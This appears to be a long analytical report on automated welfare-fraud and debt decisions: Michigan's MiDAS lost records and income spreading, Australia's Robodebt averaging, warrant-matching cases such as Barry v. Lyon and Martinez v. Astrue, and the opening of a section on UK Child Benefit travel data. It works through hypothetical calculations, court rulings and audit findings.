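if she meant to mislead = 0.60 + 0.40 × L

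if she did not = 0.40 + 0.60 × L

| Share of replies lost (L) | Fraud findings | Findings against people who did not mean to mislead | Chance that a finding is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 440 | 320 | 27% |
| 50% | 720 | 560 | 22% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |

When no replies are lost, silence is weak evidence of intent, raising its probability from 20% to 27%. When the system loses every reply, a blank record is no evidence of intent, yet the system makes more than twice as many fraud findings. A manager who judged the system by the number of findings would think it was improving. The example assumes that the system loses replies from honest and dishonest people at the same rate. If honest people are more likely to fax a long explanation, an unreadable archive will hurt them more.

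A safer system would have a third outcome. It would mark the field as unknown, record why it was blank if anyone knew, and hold the fraud case until a person had searched the archive and the old files and asked the claimant and the employer. During the hold, no appeal deadline would run and no collection would start. If the search found nothing and the agency had no other evidence, the agency would close the case, because it is making the accusation and can't support it. The hold should apply only to the fraud decision, not to benefits the claimant is still drawing.

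Waiting for a check of the source records would have used staff time and let some people keep money they had taken dishonestly. The agency already got a third of its tasks from the old system, and its backlog would have grown. But many of the claims were years old, some going back to 2007, so waiting on those would not have added to the benefits paid out. A wrong finding could cost a claimant five times the disputed amount.

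Keeping the database entry is not enough either. *MI SB0806*, from the Michigan Legislature's 2011–2012 session, set the same minimum retention period for electronically stored records as for the originals. It also allowed computer printouts as evidence if the original documents would have been admissible. A judge may therefore have a printout to consider after the original is gone, but the printout will lack any answer that was dropped in the conversion.

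### The agency's explanations

Agency officials would not confirm or deny to the Free Press that there had been a conversion problem. Dave Murray, the spokesman for the state official in charge of the matter, called it "a very technical question" and said most of the leadership had changed since. He hoped to have an answer by the end of the day but never gave one, despite repeated requests.

Another spokesman, Ken Silfven, had blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, he said there was "nothing wrong with the system" and that federal time limits meant the agency "can't wait forever" to decide. Employers' mistakes may have caused some of the flags, but they would not explain why the agency overlooked Gazza's form, which was in its own archive, or what Kester had reported, which its representative confirmed.

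The argument from time limits is even weaker. When a state doubts a current claim, the federal time limit requires it to settle the question or pay, so running out of time favors the claimant. The limit is no reason to accuse someone of fraud over a claim that ended years ago.

The agency had warnings more than a year before it switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its representative conceded Kester's case in April 2014, and CSG's report on missing documents followed in May. Michigan Public's *Report reveals problems with state unemployment insurance software before fraud scandal* (2017) also describes agency emails showing concern about the system from its early days. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director at the time, later testified that she knew of no issues beyond "a hiccup here or there", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. She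 may not have known of any, since an individual appeal decision would not necessarily reach a director and CSG's reports were mostly favorable. If so, the agency had no working way to pass what its staff learned at hearings to the people who controlled the software.

### What the audits tested

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General published *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* in February 2016. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the audit's findings on fraud cases, appeals, security and access controls, but mentioned no test of whether the old records had converted correctly. In its reply, the agency said that the MiDAS servers had suffered no "loss of data since implementation". Even if true, that statement does not cover records lost during the conversion or faxes stored in FileNet that MiDAS could not read.

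FOX 17 reported that another state audit that year found the agency needed to do better at obtaining information before finding fraud. This criticism is consistent with all three faults but does not measure any of them. In its response to a later fraud audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged "significant challenges" with its existing database, which an audit completed in May 2022 had identified. That audit was completed more than eight years after the conversion, so it is weak evidence of what happened in 2013.

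Better support comes from *Those Wronged By Unemployment System Get Their Chance* (2019), by Zachary Gorchow of the Gongwer News Service. Gorchow wrote that separate records requests by Gongwer and the Free Press had shown that MiDAS lacked access to older case files. This had also caused problems in the system for employers' unemployment taxes, which suggests that the data had a fault separate from the rules for finding fraud. However, the two news organizations may have relied on some of the same agency papers, so their findings are not fully independent.

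### How many cases each fault caused

Nobody has published a count of the cases that involved lost or unreadable records. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the automated period. The newspaper's article describes only four fraud appeals in detail and reports that many other decisions mentioned the data problem, but only claimants who appealed got a decision. Judges also didn't need to determine what was wrong with the software, because they could rule for a claimant if the agency hadn't proved fraud.

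Lost or unreadable records are unlikely to explain most of the 93% error rate in the article's title. Four of the five claimants who sued the contractors never answered their questionnaires, so they would have received default findings even with a perfect conversion and a readable archive. The causes also overlap. Gazza's case may have required both an unreadable fax and a rule that treated a missing answer as fraud. Repairing the archive would have helped him but not Michelle Davison, whose questionnaire went to an old address. Holding unanswered cases for a person to examine could have helped both, so changing the rule is the more important repair.

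The agency could have measured these faults when it reviewed the automated findings. Staff could have taken a random sample of the findings it reversed, searched FileNet, the old system's files and MiDAS for the record that cleared each claimant, and noted where they found it or that it was gone. Gorchow wrote in 2019 that the state had never really said what went wrong, and that Michelle Beebe, the director brought in to repair the agency, had said she couldn't spare the time to find out.

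In November 2022 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS (*Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). Any records moved to the new system could be lost in the same way. Before relying on them, staff could check a random sample of old cases to confirm that every document and answer had arrived and that the new software could use it.

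## Averaged income used in place of actual pay

In Nathan Gazza's case, the record was a fax that MiDAS could not read. In other cases, an agency may have no record of weekly earnings, only the total that an employer reported for a quarter or a year. Income averaging spreads that total evenly over the weeks or fortnights of the period. In Michigan this was called income spreading. Dana earned $2,600 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and nothing in the other eight, but averaging would show her earning $200 every week.

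An averaged income figure is calculated from a total and contains no more information than that total. It is easy to mistake for a pay record because it shows an amount for each week.

### How an average creates a debt

The average itself takes one division:

averaged pay = total pay reported for the period ÷ number of weeks or fortnights in the period

The agency then recalculates the benefit as if the person had earned that amount all along, and treats the difference as a debt:

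debt = sum, over the fortnights claimed, of (benefit paid − benefit due on the averaged pay)

Lee, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, or $26,000 in total. Lee then loses the job and has no pay for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight, or $7,800 in total. In this example, a claimant can earn up to $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

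Averaging gives Lee $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight. That income would reduce the benefit by ($1,000 − $150) × 0.50 = $425, so the agency concludes that it overpaid Lee by $425 in each of 13 fortnights. It calculates a debt of $5,525, although Lee owes nothing.

Now suppose two other people also earn $26,000 for the year and draw $600 in benefits for each of the same 13 fortnights, but falsely report no earnings. One earns $1,000 every fortnight of the year. The other works only during the claim and earns $2,000 a fortnight, which is too much to qualify for any benefit.

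| When the person earned the $26,000 | Correct debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Only in fortnights without a claim (Lee) | $0 | $5,525 |
| Evenly through the year | $5,525 | $5,525 |
| Only in fortnights with a claim | $7,800 | $5,525 |

All three get the same debt because averaging ignores when they were paid, which is how they differ. The debt is correct only for the person with steady pay. Averaging undercharges the person who worked throughout the claim by $2,275, so it doesn't reliably recover the full debt even from people who hide their wages.

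Averaging is harmless when pay is steady throughout the year. When pay varies, the yearly average lies between average pay during the claim and average pay outside it. People usually claim because they are earning less than at other times, and the average then overstates their earnings during the claim. If a person earned nothing while claiming, any pay at other times in the year makes the average wrong for every fortnight of the claim. Whether the error produces a debt depends on how much the rules let a claimant earn.

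Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for Australia's inquiry into Robodebt, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that people who do not work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to averaging errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

More precise dates would help some people. If Lee's employer had reported when the job ended, the agency could have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights Lee worked, and there would have been no debt. An employer's total is also better evidence against someone who claimed benefits in every fortnight of a job. If that person declared less than the employer paid over the same dates, some earnings must be missing from the declarations. Even then, the total doesn't show which fortnights the missing earnings belong to or how much benefit the agency overpaid.

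### Michigan's income spreading

The Michigan agency adopted averaging on the advice of its consultant, CSG, which told it to "prorate earnings" as a last resort, when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. Under the Department of Labor's guidance, a quarterly total is not enough to find an overpayment in those cases. CSG's proposal was to divide that total and use the result in place of the missing evidence. Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had not reviewed whether the practice was legal, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

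A fraud finding requires both an overpayment and intent. The overpayment could be calculated from averaged income and the intent then inferred from an unanswered questionnaire, so a case might reach a fraud penalty with no direct evidence of either.

Khadija Cole's file contains the clearest evidence of averaging. She drew benefits from March 1 to June 28, 2014. On February 27, 2015, the agency issued a notice finding that she had received exactly $733.45 in wages in every week from April 5 to June 28. Those 13 weeks almost match the second quarter of the year. Dividing a quarterly total of $9,534.85 by 13 would produce the weekly figure, although the court did not report what her employer had filed.

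The agency also listed an overpayment of exactly $362 for each of those weeks. The sums are easy to check:

overpaid benefits = 13 × $362 = $4,706

penalty = 4 × $4,706 = $18,824

total = $4,706 + $18,824 = $23,530

The December 2020 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gives both parts correctly but lists the total as $24,530, which is $1,000 too high. The agency's final assessment was higher for both parts, at $4,950 in benefits and $19,346 in penalties. The extra $244 in benefits may come from a separate case about one week of Cole's vacation pay. That case would not fully explain the $522 increase in penalties, because the double rate for small overpayments would add only $488.

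Identical weekly wages are strong evidence that somebody divided a total by 13, but they don't prove that Cole was out of work in those weeks, since a person on a fixed salary would have the same figures. The judge called the spreading policy "arbitrary" and accepted that there was evidence it had caused the flag, but he was deciding only whether she could sue. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy. People have reasons to sign such a settlement that are unrelated to what they earned in a particular week, and the same caution applies to Kristen Mendyk's admission.

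The best source on the scale of the practice is the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 3 of that year, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 fraud cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged wages over a whole quarter. These were about 4,950 cases, or roughly a third of all those reviewed. Another 15% of the reversals were due to new information from the claimant, and 7.5% were due to information that reached the agency only after its decision.

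The 72% does not cover every false accusation in Michigan, because it leaves out more than 20,000 fully automated cases, which the agency had reviewed in 2016. The computer had identified the 28,000 cases, but staff had some part in them, so employee involvement did not keep averaged wages out of fraud findings.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been honest. The Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaged wages as evidence that someone worked during a particular period, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency said was often difficult to get. Some of the 4,950 people it had accused had presumably worked while claiming, but the agency couldn't tell which ones.

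### How Robodebt worked

Australia used averaging on a much larger scale. Its benefits office, Centrelink, was then part of the Department of Human Services (DHS), while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, describes Robodebt as a debt assessment and recovery scheme that ran under several names from early 2015 until late 2019.

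The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, collected more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Its overview chapter, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compares the scheme with DHS's earlier practice. The department already matched its records against tax data, but it used a discrepancy as a reason to look at the file. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the cases with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the question, required the employer to provide detailed pay information.

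Robodebt kept the data match but removed most of the steps that had followed it. Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office for a year with the earnings that the person had declared to Centrelink each fortnight. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the person, who had to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply or did not explain the difference, the software averaged the employer's figure over the dates the employer had given. Those dates could cover the whole tax year even if the job had lasted a few months. DHS assumed that it had overpaid the person in any fortnight when the averaged pay was more than they could earn without losing benefit.

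Replying could also lead to a debt. Some people logged in and confirmed the employer's name and the year's income because both were correct. Nobody warned them that DHS would then average that income and bill them for the resulting debt.

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and it told officers to send callers back to the website. The online system worked so badly that the department later had to bring in many temporary staff. Their job was to handle enquiries rather than check payslips, and the department kept the default calculation.

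Once a debt existed, DHS deducted repayments from the benefits of current claimants and required former claimants to agree to a payment plan. If former claimants did not respond, it sent in debt collectors and could take their tax refunds. It often added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), about 72% of debts in the first online version included this penalty. The penalty required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, which an average could not provide.

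DHS could use this method without software. In a 2015 version of the program, staff did the steps by hand and still relied on annual tax data when a person didn't respond. Automation let DHS make the mistake more often. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

### How many people and debts

Published figures for the size of Robodebt range from under 100,000 to more than 850,000 because they count different things.

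| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments from three tax years that DHS planned to review |
| 99,404 | People with debts based on averaging by January 27, 2017 |
| About 381,000 | People to whom the government later returned money |
| More than 500,000 | People affected, according to the Australian government |

The first figure is the easiest to misuse because it counts discrepancies before anyone had established whether each one involved an overpayment. The Royal Commission considered the figure a poor basis for predicting savings, partly because officers had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most promising files for each of those years and had probably found most of the money.

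The last figure comes from Prime Minister Albanese's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The difference between it and the 381,000 may be mostly people who had a debt but had paid none of it when the government dropped its claims.

None of the four figures is a count of debts. The overview chapter says that debts worth $1.751 billion were written off but doesn't give their number, and a person reviewed for several tax years could have more than one. The best-supported figure is that about 381,000 people had paid money towards debts that DHS had based wholly or partly on averages. Some of them may have owed money, but the government gave the money back without checking each person's payslips, so nobody knows how many had been overpaid.

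### Deanna Amato's six fortnights

Deanna Amato's case is one of the rare ones with calculations from both averaged income and actual pay. She worked for the same employer for a full tax year, but in February she began studying and went from full-time to casual work. From April to June she received Austudy, a payment for students, and her debt concerned six fortnights in those months. The annual total included her full-time wages, so averaging it overstated her income in those fortnights almost fourfold. Exact employment dates would not have corrected the error, because she never left the job.

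Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left almost three years earlier, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. She learned of the debt almost a year after Centrelink had recorded it, when the tax office took her refund of more than $1,700. After she sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get her payslips from her employers and recalculated the debt.

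| | From averaged tax data | From payslips |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the six fortnights | Almost four times her actual pay | Her actual pay |
| Amount owed | $3,215.38 | $1.48 |

Centrelink waived the $1.48. A freedom-of-information request later showed that, by the agency's own calculations, it had underpaid her by just over $480. Both figures can be correct if the $1.48 covers only the fortnights in which Centrelink overpaid her, but Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, does not explain the difference.

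Other accounts give a lower figure for the original debt. A 2019 press report in the AI Incident Database gives $2,900, which would fit if the $3,215.38 includes the 10% penalty ($3,215.38 ÷ 1.10 = $2,923.07). Another page by Victoria Legal Aid gives $2,754, which the penalty does not explain. Whichever figure is correct, using the payslips reduced the debt by more than 99.9%.

An earlier client of Victoria Legal Aid, Madeleine Masterton, had a debt of $3,725.04 from a time when she was studying and working part time. Within a week of her lawsuit in February 2019, Centrelink cut it to $602.87. Centrelink then recalculated a second time without averaging, accepted the income she had originally declared, and found no debt. In her case the agency didn't need a payslip, because her fortnightly declarations had been in its own records from the start.

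Payslips have limits as evidence too, because each one gives a total for a pay period. University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) describes "income apportionment", which Centrelink used when a person's pay cycle and reporting fortnight did not line up. Suppose a payslip shows $700 for two weeks, but all the shifts were in the first week and a new reporting fortnight began with the second. Spreading the $700 evenly would put $350 in a fortnight when the person did no work. Centrelink stopped using this method in 2020, and in 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found it unlawful. The error is the same kind as Robodebt's but usually much smaller, because it moves pay by days instead of months. A roster or timesheet would show which days the person worked.

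### The legal advice and the officials' defence

Government lawyers questioned averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, DSS's in-house lawyers advised that the Social Security Act required the department to consider a person's actual income in each fortnight, and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser warned at the same time that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, DHS told two ministers in a briefing that DSS believed the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed the briefing.

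By early March the warning had disappeared. Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of a proposal that did not mention averaging, the one feature that the department's lawyers had doubted. The proposal also stated that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income.

Before 2015, DHS averaged pay only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that the result matched their real income. Robodebt did without this check by someone who knew the facts. Officials later argued, among other defences, that averaging was established practice, which was only partly true. The Goulburn Post reported that the Royal Commission rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was established practice.

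In January 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, a DSS lawyer offered a second defence, advising that the department could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given the chance to supply details but had not. The advice cited no statute or court decision. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel at DHS, recalled telling a colleague that month that the arguments for averaging were "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). He urged the department to get outside legal advice.

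While the Ombudsman was investigating the scheme, DSS at first gave him only the 2017 advice. When he pressed for any earlier advice on whether the law needed to change, senior DSS officials handed over the 2014 advice. They explained the conflict between the two by saying that DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. The Royal Commission found this explanation false, because the plan had always included that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system produced accurate debts "based on the available information", and ministers relied on that report for years. That is a weak standard when the agency has chosen not to obtain the payslips, since Amato's $3,215.38 was also accurate on the annual total alone.

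Tribunal members canceled individual debts on the ground that an average could not prove what a person had earned. DHS corrected those cases but kept using the method. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so few outsiders could see the pattern. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. DSS never had the draft finalized and did not act on it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion. DHS then took six weeks to pass the advice to DSS, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

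On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop basing debts solely on averaged tax data. Eight days later, the Federal Court declared the demand on Amato invalid because the debt had been calculated as if she had earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. The decision-maker had no evidence for this, and her own declarations contradicted it. The penalty and the seizure of her refund were invalid too. Both sides had agreed to the order, so no judge ruled on averaging after a contested hearing. The concession still matters because the government made it against its own financial interest and on its senior lawyer's advice.

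### Findings about individual officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that the NACC declined to investigate in June 2024, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. By then, a separate public service inquiry had found that four current and three former officials had breached their obligations.

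The National Anti-Corruption Commission later reversed its decision and opened an investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

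The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former head of DHS. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Independent Australia's opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticizes the decision to hear the witnesses in private.

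The investigators looked at whether six people had acted corruptly at particular moments, and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. Clearing an official of corruption does not contradict the Royal Commission's view that the method was unlawful and unfair. The two adverse findings do make it harder to describe averaging as an honest technical error that nobody had noticed, because both concern information withheld or distorted when another body could have questioned the scheme.

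### Who should have to produce the payslips

Defenders of averaging also had a practical argument. A worker is likely to have payslips or bank statements, while employers may be slow to answer, as Michigan found, and an agency with hundreds of thousands of discrepancies can't easily pursue them all. On this view, the averaged figure is provisional and anyone it misdescribes can correct it, so the agency has only moved the work of proof to the person who holds the evidence. Also, if an unanswered letter always closed the case, people who had hidden their wages would have a strong reason not to answer.

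The argument is reasonable about who should gather the evidence. An agency can fairly ask a current claimant for last month's payslips. But under Robodebt, the claimant also lost if nobody produced any evidence. People who challenged a debt were often told that Centrelink would not reconsider it until they sent payslips or bank statements.

Many claimants no longer had their payslips. The scheme covered earnings going back about five years, and when it began, the DHS website told people to keep payslips for only six months. A claimant who followed that advice could have thrown away a payslip from early 2011 later that year, about five years before DHS asked for it. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. When claimants declared their earnings, they had been given no reason to expect that DHS would ask for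 payslips years later.

A failure to reply was also weak evidence of what someone had earned, because DHS wrote to former claimants at the addresses it had on file, which were often years out of date. Its 2015 pilots showed that only about 40% of people made contact, so it could expect most cases to end in averaging. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averages, which is too many for averaging to count as a last resort.

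The employer has the same pay records, so the claim that the worker holds the payslips is also only half true. DHS had legal power to demand these records from employers and had done so routinely before Robodebt. It obtained Amato's records after she sued. InnovationAus' *Centrelink folds in Robodebt case* reports that she was "stunned that it was recalculated so easily". A former casual worker has no comparable power over an employer who ignores her, so for many of these debts the agency could most reliably obtain old pay records.

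The legal objection is that the Social Security Act required a decision-maker to be satisfied that a debt existed, and an annual total is not evidence that a person earned a given amount in a given fortnight. It can make sense to expect an answer from someone once there is evidence against them, but under Robodebt, people had to disprove a figure that nobody had supported. They had also already declared their income each fortnight, and although those declarations might have been false, they at least covered the right fortnights.

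The incentive problem remains, because an agency that can't get records from the claimant or the employer has to drop some cases against people who did hide their wages, as Michigan probably did in its 2017 review. No one has measured that loss. Averaging is a poor way to prevent it, because it would charge Lee as much as the person who worked through the whole claim. The agency could instead focus on demanding records from employers in the cases with the largest discrepancies, as DHS officers used to do. The Royal Commission doubted whether many of the smaller debts were worth pursuing, since some might have cost more to recover than they brought in.

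The Solicitor-General's advice did not rule out averaging where other evidence shows that the person earned a consistent income over periods that exactly match the employer's dates. A contract for a fixed salary, with confirmed start and end dates and no unpaid leave, might be enough. The agency could then divide the annual total without collecting 26 payslips, because it would already have evidence that the pay was the same on each one.

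## Flags taken from another agency's list

The pay figures used in Robodebt came from the tax office, which had collected them to calculate people's annual tax. Benefit agencies also rely on police databases, airline records and lists of suspected fraudsters. The people who make these entries do so for their own purposes, so an entry can be correct and still lead to a wrong decision about benefits.

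### What a transfer can lose

Suppose a benefit agency matches Dana, the invented shop worker, to a police list of arrest warrants. The warrant authorizes the police to arrest her, but if the agency's rules forbid payments to fugitives, it may treat the entry as proof that she has fled.

The list may also be incomplete. The police file might contain a note that Dana still lives at her usual address and that officers do not plan to arrest her, while the list has only her name, date of birth and alleged offense. Or the entry may be out of date because a court dismissed the charge years ago and nobody removed the warrant from the database.

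The entry may not refer to Dana at all. Some false links are coincidences, and an agency can estimate how many to expect:

coincidental matches = people on benefits × people on the list × chance that two unrelated people share a name and birth date

As an illustration, if an agency compares 1 million recipients with 100,000 warrants, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching by coincidence, it should expect 100 coincidental matches. If another 2,000 recipients do have warrants, about 5% of all the matches are wrong. A national agency with ten times as many recipients and warrants would have ten times as many genuine matches but a hundred times as many coincidental ones. A third of its matches (10,000 of 30,000) would then link a warrant to the wrong person.

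Matching on Social Security numbers as well would remove nearly all the coincidental matches. It would not help if a relative had given Dana's details to the police when they arrested him, because the warrant would then contain her details.

### Michigan's "fleeing felon" matches

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the US government funds and the states run, helps poor households buy food. Federal law excludes anyone who is "fleeing to avoid prosecution" for a felony. In October 2011 Michigan introduced a broader ban on anyone whom police could arrest on an outstanding felony warrant. The state's welfare department, a separate agency from the one that ran MiDAS, began enforcing the ban by computer in January 2013.

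Software compared the department's list of recipients with the felony warrants in a state police database. When it found a match, it closed the person's case and produced a notice ending the benefit, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), so the match also served as the determination.

A warrant directs the police to arrest someone but does not order that person to surrender, as Judge Judith Levy pointed out in *Barry v. Corrigan*, a 2015 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that the Sixth Circuit later upheld. Someone who has never heard of the warrant can live openly at home for years without fleeing. To flee from prosecution, a person has to act with the intent to avoid it, and a list of warrants contains no record of either the act or the intent.

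A federal rule that took effect in November 2015 sets four conditions for calling someone a fleeing felon. There must be a felony warrant, the person must know about it or have had good reason to expect it, and the person must have done something to avoid arrest. The police must also be actively seeking the person, which means they intend to enforce the warrant within 20 to 30 days. The police list could show only that there was a warrant.

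Kenneth Anderson, one of the people who sued, needed oxygen 24 hours a day and could not walk unassisted. In 2009 the police questioned him about his nephew's drugs, which they had found in his home, but did not arrest him or mention a warrant. The department later refused him food assistance, and his caseworker told him there was a felony warrant for possessing heroin. Even if the warrant was meant for him and the charge had some basis, the warrant was not evidence that he was running from the police.

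In some cases the department had better evidence and disregarded it. If a recipient came to a local office to ask about a disqualification, an agent from the department's inspector general checked whether the warrant was still active and asked the police whether they would come and arrest the person. Staff had instructions to disqualify the person from food assistance even if the police declined.

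The state argued that issuing a warrant already counted as actively seeking someone. Levy answered that this would make the word "actively" redundant. The state also blamed any harm on errors in the police database, and pointed out that hearings had reversed only 13 disqualifications between February 2013 and August 2014, although the match had found 4,562 people in its first two months.

Thirteen reversals are weak evidence that the other decisions were right. Under Michigan's law, a warrant was enough to stop benefits, so a person who had one but was not fleeing could still lose the hearing. The notices did not identify the warrant, and the department told its staff not to disclose it, which made it hard to prepare a challenge. Levy accepted the plaintiffs' point that the database errors had harmed nobody until the department used them to stop benefits.

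### Walter Barry's warrant

Walter Barry, a disabled man who lived with his mother in Detroit, received $186 a month in food assistance. In December 2012 the department told him his benefits would end because of a "criminal justice disqualification". His mother, Elaine, took him to the Detroit police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal history with them. On January 31, 2013, an administrative law judge found that the department could not support the disqualification and ordered it to keep paying.

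But the warrant was still in the database. In May, an employee of the inspector general's office said she had personally verified it there and that it dated from September 1989, which confirmed only that the entry existed. Barry's caseworker wrote that the worker "had to follow procedure and close the case again".

Barry received his July benefits only after he sued. In August the police traced the case behind the warrant and confirmed that he was not the man they wanted. His brother Darryl had given Walter's name when the police arrested Darryl about 25 years earlier. In October, someone at Wayne County wrote in an email that the case had been dismissed in 1989, that no warrant was outstanding and that the entry would be removed from the database.

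In September 2014 the inspector general's office called Elaine to say her son had outstanding warrants. She took him to the police for the third time, and an officer found that his name was still in the system. This may have been a different entry, since Levy counted at least two felony warrants in Barry's name for acts he had not committed.

The 1989 entry had the wrong man's name from the start, and it was obsolete within months. More exact matching of names and birth dates would only have linked it to Barry more strongly. The useful evidence was in the police case file and Barry's fingerprints, and the department could have asked the police to check both before it sent the first notice.

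In January 2015, Levy barred the state from disqualifying people solely because of a warrant, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed her decision in August 2016. The ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process*, a summary by one of the groups that brought the case, estimates that about 20,000 people were eligible for back payments or future assistance and that the state owed $60 million in past benefits. The case closed in 2021. Not all of the 20,000 people were innocent of the charges. The Sixth Circuit accepted that some people covered by the case might have been fleeing, but the department had never tried to find out which ones.

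### Social Security's warrant matches

Michigan began its automatic matching after a much larger federal agency, the Social Security Administration (SSA), had given up a similar practice. The law barred the SSA, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, from paying people who were fleeing a felony charge, unless there was good cause to pay them. The SSA's policy was to suspend payments solely because of an outstanding felony warrant, as its Office of the Inspector General (2009) explained to a congressional subcommittee.

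The plaintiffs who challenged this policy in *Martinez v. Astrue* alleged that the agency relied on matching a name and either a birth date or a Social Security number, according to the Center for HIV Law and Policy's *Martinez v. Astrue, Settlement Agreement* (2009). The Los Angeles Times' *$500-million settlement reached in suspension of Social Security benefits* reported that the suspensions included cases of mistaken identity and warrants for bounced checks or traffic violations. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told the newspaper that "virtually none" of those cut off were felons using their benefits to evade the police. He was arguing for his clients, but the agency could not have given a better estimate if it had never asked whether people were fleeing.

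Warrant matches could also create debts. If the agency learned of a warrant long after a court issued it, the agency could treat the benefits it had paid in the meantime as an overpayment.

A federal court approved a nationwide settlement on September 24, 2009, according to the Social Security Administration's *What the Martinez Settlement Means to You*. Since April 1, 2009, the only felony warrants that have justified a suspension are those for escape from custody, flight to avoid prosecution or confinement, and a combined category called flight-escape, according to the agency's guidance (Social Security Administration, 2023).

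The Los Angeles Times reported that up to 200,000 people were covered. *Did Social Security Stop Your Benefits Because You Had an Arrest Warrant?*, a Mass Legal Services handout for claimants, explains that the agency had to repay about 80,000 of those people everything it had withheld or collected. The total could exceed $500 million, an average of about $6,250 each. The agency also had to stop collecting most warrant-based debts.

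Under the settlement, the agency must keep paying even a person who is hiding from a robbery charge, unless the warrant is for flight or escape. In return, it no longer has to investigate what thousands of people knew and intended, because the warrants it still uses at least allege the conduct that the law penalizes. The 2015 federal rule on food assistance lets states use this shorter test instead of establishing the four conditions.

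*Martinez* did not cover warrants for breaking the terms of probation or parole. The law let the agency suspend benefits to someone who "is violating" those terms, and the agency accepted a warrant alleging a violation as proof of one. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reading in *Clark v. Astrue* (2010). A later order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York quotes the Second Circuit's finding that the agency had treated the warrant as "sufficient and irrebuttable evidence". Someone who had kept every parole appointment could therefore lose benefits because of an accusation, with no way to disprove it.

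The New York court then certified a nationwide class of people whose suspensions, denials or overpayment findings rested only on such a warrant. The agency stopped these suspensions on May 9, 2011, and the court issued its final order on April 13, 2012, according to the Social Security Administration's *Clark Court Order* (2024). Michigan started its own warrant match nine months after the final order.

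### UK travel records and Child Benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after a claim begins, HMRC may not hear from a parent again until the child turns 16. HMRC estimated that it was losing £10 million to £30 million a year to people who had moved abroad without telling it. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest official account of HMRC's response in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

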